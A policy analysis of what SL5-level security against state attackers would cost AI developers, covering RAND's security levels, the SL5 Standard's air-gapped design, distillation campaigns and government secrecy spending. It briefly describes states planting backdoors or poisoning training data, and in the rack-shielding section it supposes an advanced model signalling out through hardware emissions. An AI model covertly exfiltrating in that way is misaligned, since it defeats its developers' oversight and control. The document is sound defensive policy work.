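# The cost of intelligence-grade security for AI developers in competition

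## What intelligence-grade security asks of an AI developer

Intelligence-grade security for artificial intelligence (AI) is protection strong enough to stop the best-resourced state intelligence services from stealing or sabotaging an advanced AI system. Most of its methods come from how governments guard classified information, such as vetting staff, constructing windowless buildings, disconnecting networks from the internet and letting nobody near the most sensitive material alone. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, would have to adopt these methods while competing hard with one another. This protection costs money and slows work, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind its rivals. The cost depends on which protections are needed, which in turn depends on what a state attacker would want to steal or sabotage.

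### Model weights, theft and sabotage

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The research organization RAND (2024), whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* gave the field much of its vocabulary, focused on the weights because they combine the results of everything expensive about developing a model in one object. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Rebuilding the weights from scratch takes data, chips and research know-how, while a thief who has the file needs only enough computing power to run it and the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which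 the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

A state has reasons to steal model weights beyond saving money. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove that training, as Lisa Thiergart (2025) said in the talk *Security*. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works out how AI companies could withstand state attackers. The developer also loses any say over who uses the stolen model and for what. And a model good enough to do AI research would speed up the state's own AI program.

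The techniques and design know-how behind AI models are worth stealing, as well as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 report, examines them. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, two years' worth of techniques would cut a thief's computing needs to roughly an eighth. Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen technique is useless without chips and engineers but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A technique may also take only a few sentences to explain, so someone could leak it in conversation, which is impossible with a file of several terabytes.

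A developer whose model is stolen still has a working model and loses only exclusive use of it, whereas sabotage damages the model or stops the work. An attacker might poison the training data, tamper with the weights, or knock out the data center. Thiergart argued that states would remain interested in sabotage even if Chinese developers caught up with American ones, because near the point where AI models do most of the research on their successors, progress may compound so fast that a developer that loses a few weeks never regains its place. This is a conjecture, and Thiergart granted that nobody knows how long recovery would take. The firm Gladstone AI reported in April 2025 that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relays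 a worry that repairs could be slow, since China makes most of the replacement generators and transformers and might delay shipping them.

Whether a developer guards against sabotage as well as theft affects the cost. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft. The Task Force's later standard also covers sabotage, but a developer that mainly fears the theft of weights and encryption keys may apply a different, presumably smaller, set of its building rules.

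### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 report, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They cataloged 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons, and sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Security levels SL1 to SL5 each describe the protection a system needs against the attacker class of the same number.

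| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
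| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access that took decades to build |

The attacker at SL5 has a hundred times the budget and ten times the workforce of the attacker at SL4. A top cyber power can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year but only a handful at the SL5 scale, so a developer needs SL5 only if some state would rank it among its few most important targets. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously, saying that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers but only that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system stops most of them.

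The dollar figures understate what a state can bring to an attack because they leave out its standing infrastructure, legal cover and ability to tap communication networks. RAND warns against treating a hacking tool's open-market price as the cost of an attack, because a state that has already developed the tool can reuse it at little extra cost.

The levels are cumulative. SL1 and SL2 require good ordinary practice, carried out without gaps. At SL3 the developer sharply reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4 it stops relying on software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points and builds specialized hardware instead. SL5 requires complete isolation of the stored weights, supervision of everyone who comes near them, and protection equal to what the US government requires for its most closely held Top Secret material. RAND also calls for independent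 layers of defense, two at SL3, four at SL4, and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who breaks one still faces the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 today, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough for one kind of SL5 site, a data center that only runs trained models. The design relies on strict partitions and one-way data links. Such a site has little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A research laboratory that changes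 its software every day could not work under those limits.

### The SL5 Standard as one design

The SL5 Task Force addressed the harder case, a company that is still building its models. The project began in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, and has about 100 technical contributors from AI companies, government and data center operators. In March 2026 it published a first draft, version 0.1, of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft adds to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s general catalog of security controls and covers only the measures that take years to prepare. NIST has since issued its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which makes only basic recommendations.

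Thiergart and colleagues assume RAND's strongest attacker, which has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure and access. The defender they mainly consider is a developer close to fully automating AI research, which would earn more and more from using its best model internally and less from selling access to it. That assumption matters because their design starts by giving up internet access.

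The developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on what the draft calls the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Customers reach models over the internet, so the developer cannot sell access to a model kept only on this network. The network can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, provided that each site meets the same physical rules. Every link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Thiergart had warned in 2025 that hardly any frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data center, and a network with several sites lets them work elsewhere.

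The SL5 Network contains smaller isolated zones, called Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights of the models the developer has judged to need SL5. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Only tested, cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. The rest of the network has looser rules. Research experiments designed by a model, for instance, run outside the enclaves on confined machines with few privileges. But a researcher who wants to try something on the weights themselves has to write the code elsewhere, wait for it to be tested and signed, and then send it in.

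The cap on outgoing data provides much of the protection against theft. Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how many bytes can leave each second, and copying out a file of size *S* at a rate *r* takes *S*/*r* seconds regardless of the thief's skill. If the weights fill two terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes a second, a full copy takes 20 million seconds, or more than seven months, even if no alarm goes off and the thief has the whole channel. The model size and cap in this example are hypothetical, since Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to set the limit by the size of its models.

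The same cap also limits legitimate work. At 100 kilobytes a second, an enclave could send out roughly 20,000 tokens of plain text a second, which 400 copies of a model would use up if each wrote 50 tokens a second. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only while the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs. They suggest deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out summaries. Anything too big for the channel travels on encrypted disks. Training one model across several data centers may therefore be infeasible, because it requires a constant exchange of large updates. As a speculative workaround, the draft suggests delivering updates daily on physical media.

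The AI chips must add another layer of defense by keeping their own encryption keys, blocking access from their host computer and encrypting the data they send to one another. An attacker who takes over the host or taps a cable then cannot read the data.

A short technical idea could still leave in someone's head or over a hidden microphone despite these measures, so the design also covers buildings and people. All equipment on the SL5 Network is kept in rooms built to the rules for a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), where US agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles sound, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through interlocking double doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Phones, cameras and all wireless devices stay outside. The shell also blocks radio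 signals, because an eavesdropper can reconstruct information from the faint emissions that computers give off.

Racks that process the protected models get a second shield. It must weaken signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, which lets through one ten-billionth of their power. Besides the usual concern about eavesdroppers, Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions. They have not settled whether the racks need the full specification or a weaker one.

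Two authorized people must be present in these rooms at all times. Critical operations on the weights need two approvals, one from a custodian in the highest of the draft's five staff tiers. Only people in that tier may enter the rooms without an escort. Every terminal on the SL5 Network is in such a room, so under a literal reading, each researcher who uses the network must be either a top-tier custodian or a guest under escort. A laboratory of any size would probably find this unworkable, and a later version of the draft may well relax the rule.

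Suppliers face similar scrutiny. The developer keeps an inventory of them, passes its security requirements down to their subcontractors, and examines critical parts for tampering and counterfeits, using X-rays and other methods. It also treats outside data as a supply, keeping it in a physically separate area while software screens it for content meant to corrupt a model and human reviewers check what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing screening method can withstand a sophisticated attacker, but they still require screening, along with investment in better methods.

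### Ready to switch on within six months

The Task Force wants developers to have the option of following these rules by 2028 or 2029, but does not ask them to do so now. Once a developer decides to adopt SL5, it should be able to put it into force within six months. (The Task Force's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives the interval as three to six months.) Developers would buy early whatever takes a long time to obtain, and put off the daily restrictions on research until the danger justifies them.

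A company can presumably change its access rules or move a model to another network within six months, but it cannot build a shielded data center in that time. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can add shielding to an existing site at short notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take a similar view of the strictest protection for research know-how, because specialized construction, accreditation and building up a supply of vetted staff can each take years.

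Chips are the tighter constraint, because the developer does not make most of them. A manufacturer has to build in security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a developer must state its needs during the design stage. Nvidia's Blackwell generation falls short of the draft's requirements in at least two ways. Its memory isolation depends on the host computer's processor, and its security model does not cover physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

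Keeping the option therefore costs money even if nobody ever uses it. A developer that spends nothing until it has clear proof of a state attack will need several years, not six months. Six months is also a goal rather than a measured result, and it depends on having the buildings, chips and staff already in place.

### What the experts dispute

Experts disagree about how much of this a developer needs. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and differed on fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

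They also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens; others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Some thought limits on outgoing data were highly effective while barely disrupting legitimate use, and others thought them both ineffective and harmful. The most controversial measures were those that would do the most harm to productivity and working culture. They overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of sound basic security infrastructure and the promise of confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them.

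The later RAND study suggests that part of the disagreement comes from experts' professional backgrounds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protection was worth its cost, whereas most of those from the intelligence world thought it essential. Secrecy may explain some of this difference. Many national security experts told RAND in 2024 that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. If they are right, someone who reasons from published breaches will underrate the threat, but outsiders cannot check the experts' account.

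There is therefore no agreed list of measures on which to base a cost estimate. If the SL3 measures are enough, much of the money for shielded rooms is wasted. If no measures are enough, the same spending still delays an attack and makes it more expensive, which Thiergart considers worthwhile. The SL5 Standard falls between these views and is specific enough to price, at least roughly. Its open questions could still change the total, and several would raise it: whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether a developer gains real assurance by certifying its own buildings, and whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state.

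A developer that adopts intelligence-grade security must pay for buildings, shielding, special hardware, guards and a larger security team. Research also slows down, because researchers wait for code approval, work without the internet and share less with colleagues, and the developer may lose some of its lead over rivals. Hiring becomes harder too, since some of the people the developer most wants will fail the vetting and others will refuse to work under these conditions.

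## Four views on who should decide and who should pay

Who sets a developer's security level and who pays for it are separate questions. A government can order a company to build shielded rooms at its own expense, or it can pay for the rooms and let the company decide when to use them. Some writers on AI security want each developer to set its own level, some want a legal duty, and some want the state to fund or build the protection. Others doubt that the highest levels are worth the cost, whoever pays. Most of these writers hold more than one of these views.

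### Developers should set their own level

A developer owns its model weights, paid to create them, and loses business if a rival gets them. It also knows its own work better than a regulator does, including which researchers must handle the weights directly and which could manage with a restricted interface. This knowledge matters because small drafting choices have large effects, as with the SL5 Standard's escort rule. A company that wrote such a rule for itself could change it within days, while a regulator would probably take much longer.

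The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold opposes this position but gives one of its clearest summaries in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), an article for War on the Rocks. He attributes it to AI companies and their lobbyists, policymakers focused on innovation, and some conservatives. In his account, they argue that heavy regulation would add little because companies already want to avoid both a technical catastrophe and Chinese domination. They also argue that export controls would slow China down while American developers stayed ahead by innovating faster.

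Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current safety policy, makes a more detailed case from inside a developer, though he speaks only for himself. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that companies should seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He worries that measures staff consider unreasonable tend to backfire, because people follow the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose, and safety specialists spend their time on compliance. He does not value business goals for their own sake. He thinks companies respond best to ambitious but reachable targets, and he does not consider protection against state attackers reachable within a couple of years.

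One of Karnofsky's examples is security. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy prompted a company-wide effort to protect model weights, especially by capping outgoing data. Karnofsky thinks the company gained from building its security capacity, and he calls the caps a pretty good bet. But he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would help against a wider range of attacks. If he is right, a legal standard focused on weights could force every developer to make the same mistake, and the mistake would be harder to correct.

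The usual objection to letting a developer decide for itself is that it will wait too long. The SL5 Task Force's plan to prepare now and tighten later partly addresses this, and the developer still makes the decision. But it would have to decide when tightening costs it most, and it may know little about the threat, since governments hold much of the intelligence on state operations.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wants the government to supply some of that knowledge without setting a security level. It recommends that agencies share threat intelligence and lessons from operating secure facilities, and that public research funders work on making higher levels of protection achievable for companies. CSET calls these measures relatively light-touch, but it would still consider legislation if companies did not voluntarily disclose how they manage risks. Arnold recounts that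 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar compromise in 2025, in which the law would require developers to disclose their safety evaluations and plans for reducing risk but otherwise leave them free.

### Government should require it

Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, accepts that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Nevo gives two reasons why these companies will still buy too little security.

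External harm is the damage from an attack that falls on people other than the developer. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an American model to exploit in wartime. The backdoor does not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to look for it.

A simple model makes the gap easier to see. Suppose extra security costs a developer *C* and lowers the probability of a successful theft by *d*. The theft would cost the developer *L* and everyone else *E*. The developer gains from paying if

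*d* × *L* > *C*,

while society as a whole gains if

*d* × (*L* + *E*) > *C*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the security costs $4 billion and cuts the probability of theft by 20 percentage points, and that a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion. The developer would spend $4 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion, so it declines. Society as a whole would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion for the same $4 billion.

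Nevo's other reason is the race between American AI companies, which is so intense that a company investing heavily in security loses ground unless the other leaders do the same. In the model, a developer that acts alone also loses ground worth *R*, so it buys security only if *d* × *L* > *C* + *R*. Suppose now that the theft would cost the developer $25 billion. The security is then worth $5 billion to it and costs $4 billion, so it would buy the security if its rivals did too, but not if it had to act alone and lose another $3 billion.

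Racing and external harm call for different remedies. If racing were the only obstacle, developers would welcome a rule that bound them all, and an agreement within the industry might be enough. External harm requires a legal duty or public money, because companies that each bear a fifth of the damage would agree to too little security. A US law would still leave some of the racing problem in place, since Chinese developers would not have to obey it.

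As evidence, Nevo cites the companies' public promises at the time he wrote. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company may do more than it promises, which weakens this evidence. The press account that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 suggests that some do, though SL3 is still far from protection against a state.

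Arnold's case for a legal duty rests more on timing. Secure data centers and protected supply chains take years to build, but he expects models to approach human-level ability within months. He also thinks American authorities rely too much on catching spies after they get in. He finds Amodei's disclosure rules insufficient because a company can publish an excellent safety evaluation and still lose its model weights to Chinese intelligence.

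Arnold proposes three tiers of regulation. Low-risk models would stay unregulated apart from minimal disclosure. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information and carry out safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for particularly sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models he wants something closer to military rules:

- data centers that the government audits
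- a classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets
- federal vetting and clearance for staff, with continuous security training

A White House task force of company executives, independent computer scientists and national security officials would set the boundaries between the tiers. It would consider whether a model can make decisions autonomously, plan strategically, resist attempts to change its goals, and serve both civilian and military purposes.

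The tiers would confine the cost to a few companies, which is an advantage over a rule for the whole industry. Arnold has also written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, so he does not recommend classification lightly. The main weakness is probably the difficulty of assigning models to tiers. A developer may learn how capable a model is only after training it, when the weights have already been on systems built for a lower tier for months. His criteria are also hard to measure, and a company facing military rules would have a strong incentive to argue that its model fell just short of them.

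Not all developers oppose a binding regime. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once models can automate AI research or replace the rare experts who could design new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic will not commit to this alone. Earlier in 2026, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for everyone. It thinks the recommendations would work best if third parties governed all relevant frontier developers and judged whether their safety arguments were good enough. Karnofsky has doubts about rigid commitments but agrees that society cannot leave the matter to the companies.

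Anthropic adds that developers under a credible common regime would not need to protect their weights from one another, only from the strongest attackers outside it. This would affect the cost of a mandate. Presumably a regime that included the leading cyber powers would require much less security than one that covered only American companies. No such agreement is in prospect, however, and under a national law developers would still have to plan for attacks by foreign intelligence services.

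Karnofsky also sees a political obstacle to requiring SL5. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, and they find it much easier to require what developers already do. Nobody has reached SL5 yet, so a mandate may have to wait until a developer or the government shows that it is achievable.

### Government should fund or build it

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published by Just Security in late November 2026, argued that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". Countries do not normally expect a private company to defeat a foreign intelligence service, just as they do not expect an airline to defend the airspace it flies through. On this reasoning, the state should carry at least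 some of the burden, although a government can meet a responsibility by issuing orders as well as by paying.

The practical argument is that the state can do things no company can buy. A company's security team usually sees an attack only once it reaches the company's systems. An intelligence agency may learn of it earlier by watching the attacker, and the FBI can investigate and arrest spies on American soil. Only a government can grant a security clearance. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, concludes that private companies cannot handle the threat alone because they lack the government's "unique tools, authorities, and resources".

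The article proposes that the government help developers with security without compelling them to act. The president would designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, and a lead agency would provide security services to developers, much as the Department of Energy shares information on cyber threats with electricity companies. Agencies would also publish detailed, voluntary guidelines for protecting unreleased models.

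The state may also be able to wait longer for results. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team estimated that SL5 could take five years of research and development and massive investment. A company whose rivals release new models every few months has trouble justifying such a long project, particularly one that brings in no revenue. The speaker favored a public-private partnership but warned that government involvement has its own risks.

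Nevo has the most developed plan. The White House would coordinate a two-to-three-year effort across the defense, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies to make SL5 available in case the country needs it. Much of the work would involve sharing or developing what the market does not supply. For example, the government would release or license to industry more of its techniques for making hardware resistant to tampering, some of which it has so far kept to itself. The defense research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite vulnerable software without losing its functions, and officials would map the supply chain for AI hardware from the factory to the data center.

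Federal agencies would design a screening process for people with access to sensitive systems. Nevo expects that this may require exceptions to employment law and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would also attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using physical break-ins, unknown software flaws and insiders' credentials. Developers would have to fix the critical weaknesses quickly. This part of the plan seems especially hard to replace with private spending because no commercial testing firm can fully imitate a state attacker.

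After a feasibility study, the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would set up small pilot sites that run trained models but do not train new ones. RAND later judged this kind of site feasible with proven technology. In an emergency, the pilots could also house models whose importance became clear only after training, which would ease the problem of sorting models into Arnold's tiers. Full-scale facilities would follow, and Nevo estimates they would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with industry, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

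Nevo leaves open whether the government should require developers to adopt all this, reward them for doing so or leave it voluntary, depending on how the need develops. His account of why markets fail supports a mandate, the program he proposes is publicly funded, and his emphasis on keeping options open resembles the Task Force's approach. Arnold also combines views, since he would present security spending as "a strategic co-investment by the government" that strengthens the leading laboratories financially.

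Nevo argues that preparing the tools does not by itself slow AI progress. That is probably true of the daily restrictions, which would come later, but less certain of staffing, because the program would compete with developers for scarce chip designers and security engineers. Government ownership would also shift control, since a developer that kept its best model in a federal building would depend on the state for access to its most valuable asset. It might prefer to pay for its own building.

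### The price exceeds the benefit

The case against strong security combines several people's doubts, since no one discussed so far rejects it outright. Some of RAND's experts think no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Karnofsky does not go that far, but he thinks the measures needed against the best-resourced states are extreme and "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". He sees no way to reach such protection within about two years without pausing development or slowing it almost as much.

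If that is correct, strict security may defeat its own purpose, because a developer that adopts it falls behind, a less careful company takes the lead, and the foreign state steals from that company instead. A skeptic would rather spend the money on preparing for a world in which the theft has already happened. Nevo answers that the same program would protect AI systems against the overwhelming majority of attackers even if the strongest still got through. This seems a good reason to build strong defenses in general, but it does less to justify the most expensive step, from SL4 to SL5, which matters mainly against those strongest attackers.

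Skeptics can also point out that a rival does not need the weights to learn from a model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they can also do it with a competitor's model by sending huge numbers of questions through the ordinary customer interface and training on the replies. The resulting model is not an exact copy, but it acquires some of the abilities that the competitor paid to develop.

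In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of running such campaigns against American frontier models (Blackwood, 2026, *US agencies accuse six Chinese AI firms*). Two months later the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models in American businesses. According to the committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. One of the committees' main findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way.

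*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US policy group SCSP, compiles the most detailed figures, which come from Anthropic. Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese firms. Operators affiliated with Alibaba accounted for more than 28.8 million of these exchanges, through almost 25,000 accounts, between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy but honest customer could easily match. Many requests also reach American developers through "transfer stations", relay services that hide a user's location. These services have other customers, so traffic from a relay does not prove distillation.

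The figures are one company's allegations, and they do not show how much the Chinese firms gained. SCSP warns that benchmark scores cannot be used to separate what Chinese developers extracted from what they worked out themselves, and it credits them with genuine engineering advances. The committees' finding therefore goes further than the public evidence supports, although the committees also received classified briefings.

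Even if extraction explains only part of China's progress, it weakens the case for securing weights. The committees cite an American developer's report that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If rivals can match an important ability within five months by other means, preventing theft of the weights protects that ability for about five months. Whether this is worth billions of dollars depends on what a developer or a country can do in that time.

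Other leaks don't involve the weights. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) reports that American firms sell training data to Chinese laboratories and argues that policymakers could stop the sales under existing law. Dagher also co-wrote the Just Security article, so he evidently regards these sales as another problem for the government to address, not a reason to give up on securing the laboratories.

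The House committees' recommendations include sharing more threat information, strengthening defenses and penalizing illicit extraction, so they do not draw the skeptical conclusion either. Smalley (2026) notes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that they also want an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

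Outsiders can distill only a model they can query. The Cipher Brief's article identifies unreleased models as the main prize for a foreign state, and a model on the SL5 Network has no outside customers. The Standard's *Threat Model* counts outputs that someone could use for distillation among the assets to protect. The protection comes from keeping outsiders off the network, as the cap on outgoing data would not prevent distillation by itself. At a guess of 2,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges come to about 290 gigabytes of text, which would pass through a 100-kilobyte-a-second channel in roughly a month. Copying two terabytes of weights at that rate would take more than seven months.

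The distillation argument is therefore strong for models already on sale but weak for those a developer keeps to itself. It suggests a developer should reserve the most expensive protection for unreleased models and spend more on checking its customers' identities. A thief who took an unreleased model's weights could also distill it without limit, because the developer could not cut off access.

A last objection is that security rules that slow every experiment would also slow safety research, which uses the same models and computers as a developer's other work. Anthropic makes the related point that a careful developer that stops while others continue may lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Strict security could therefore reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk that developers build models they cannot control.

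### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement comes down to five points, and evidence can narrow most of them.

The cost of SL5 affects who can pay for it. If SL5 adds a few percent to the price of a data center that a developer would build anyway, it seems reasonable for the developer to pay. If it requires separate facilities costing tens of billions of dollars, Nevo's public program and the skeptics' suggestion of stopping at a lower security level both become more attractive.

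How much a security delay matters depends on the developer's lead. A developer six months ahead of its rivals can accept a one-month delay and still be well ahead. If the same measures took eight months, they would set it back more than theft could, at least competitively. Both Karnofsky's preference for flexibility and the skeptics' case depend on the delay being large.

Staffing could limit a developer even if it has enough money. Arnold would require federal clearance for everyone who works on high-risk models, and Nevo expects that screening may require changes to employment law. A company cannot buy clearance for a researcher whom the rules exclude. If they exclude many of the best researchers, developers would find it very hard to comply with a mandate without public help on vetting.

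Nevo expects companies to stay well below the level of security that society needs, because a breach would harm outsiders and because companies are racing each other. The most direct test of this prediction is what developers adopt voluntarily. If they spent heavily on protection against states before any law required it, that would be evidence against him. If they prepare only what is cheap and postpone the rest, the case for letting them choose becomes much weaker.

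Who should pay is partly a moral question, so evidence will not settle it completely. If a theft would mostly harm outsiders, one can argue that taxpayers should pay because they receive most of the protection. One can equally argue that the developer should pay because it created the danger and profits from the model. Nevo's point about external harm shows that somebody should spend more than developers would choose to, but it is compatible with either party paying.

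## What the US government and its contractors spend on protecting secrets

The US government has paid to protect secrets for decades, both in its own agencies and at private contractors. In fiscal 2017, the last year with an official total, agencies spent an estimated $18.39 billion on protecting classified information and contractors spent $1.49 billion. One way to estimate an AI developer's security costs is to divide these totals by something a developer also has, such as sites or revenue. This method is quick and uses real spending, but the totals are weak estimates.

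### What the agencies counted

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system for the president, began collecting cost figures in the mid-1990s. Each agency estimated its own spending, and ISOO added up the estimates. ISOO explained in its *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities* that it relied on estimates because exact accounts would have cost too much to collect.

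Agencies sorted their costs into common categories. The amounts below come from the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*.

| Category | What it pays for | Fiscal 2017 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information systems | Protecting computers and networks from intrusion, tampering and outages | $6.59 billion | 36% |
| Security management, oversight and planning | Plans, budgets, inspections | $5.45 billion | 30% |
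| Physical security | Guards, alarms, secure rooms | $2.63 billion | 14% |
| Personnel security | Checking people before and during their access | $2.14 billion | 12% |
| Education and training | Security courses and certification | $836 million | 5% |
| Classification management | Marking, tracking, storing and destroying secret material | $388 million | 2% |
| Operations security and technical countermeasures | Hiding telltale activity, searching for listening devices | $238 million | 1% |
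| Declassification | Reviewing old secrets for release | $103 million | under 1% |
| Unique items | Whatever fits nowhere else | $27 million | under 1% |

Computer systems and administration accounted for about two-thirds of the spending, and guards, alarms and secure rooms accounted for a seventh. A company with no official secrets could skip declassification and most of classification management, but this hardly changes the estimate because the two together made up less than 3 percent of the total.

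It is often unclear which costs belong in these categories. If a building houses both secret and ordinary work, someone has to decide how much of a guard's salary counts as protecting secrets. Agencies told ISOO that they struggled with such overlaps in staffing, buildings and computer systems. ISOO could not audit or reconstruct their answers, and it warned that this undermined the entire process.

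The totals also omit some of the most secretive agencies. In 2005 only the CIA was missing, because it had classified its own estimate. By fiscal 2010 the omissions included the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to the National Coalition for History. *"Top Secret America" Price Tag at Record High* (Khan, 2012) also lists the NSA as missing and cites a *New York Times* estimate that the missing agencies would have raised the 2011 government figure by roughly 14 percent, from $11.36 billion to about $13 billion. The same percentage increase would bring the 2017 figure to about $21 billion, though ISOO did not name the agencies it left out that year.

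The gap matters more for an AI developer than 14 percent suggests, because the missing agencies handle a lot of the Top Secret material whose protection SL5 is meant to match. Their spending per building or per employee would be a much better guide than a government-wide average.

### How the Defense Department surveyed contractors

Private companies that hold classified information belong to the National Industrial Security Program, which a 1993 executive order created to replace separate programs at different agencies. The Defense Department runs the program for most of the government and estimated contractors' costs for ISOO. Each approved site counts as a "cleared facility", so a large company may have many.

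The Department of Defense's *Industry Cost Collection Report Survey* covered 3,888 facilities approved for storing classified material, which the department sorted into five classes by the size and complexity of their security programs. Class AA, which had the largest and most complex programs, contained 21 facilities. Classes A, B and C contained 75, 120 and 297, and class D contained the remaining 3,375. The department surveyed every facility in classes AA, A, B and C, and a random sample of about a third of those in class D.

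It asked each facility's security officer only two questions: how much the facility spent on security labor in a year, and what percentage of its total security cost that labor represented. The department then calculated

total security cost = labor cost ÷ labor's share of the total.

Suppose a facility spends $300,000 on security labor. If the officer estimates that labor is 75 percent of total security spending, the total is $400,000, but at 60 percent it is $500,000. The labor cost can come from the company's accounts, but the percentage is the officer's estimate, and a modest error in it changes the total considerably.

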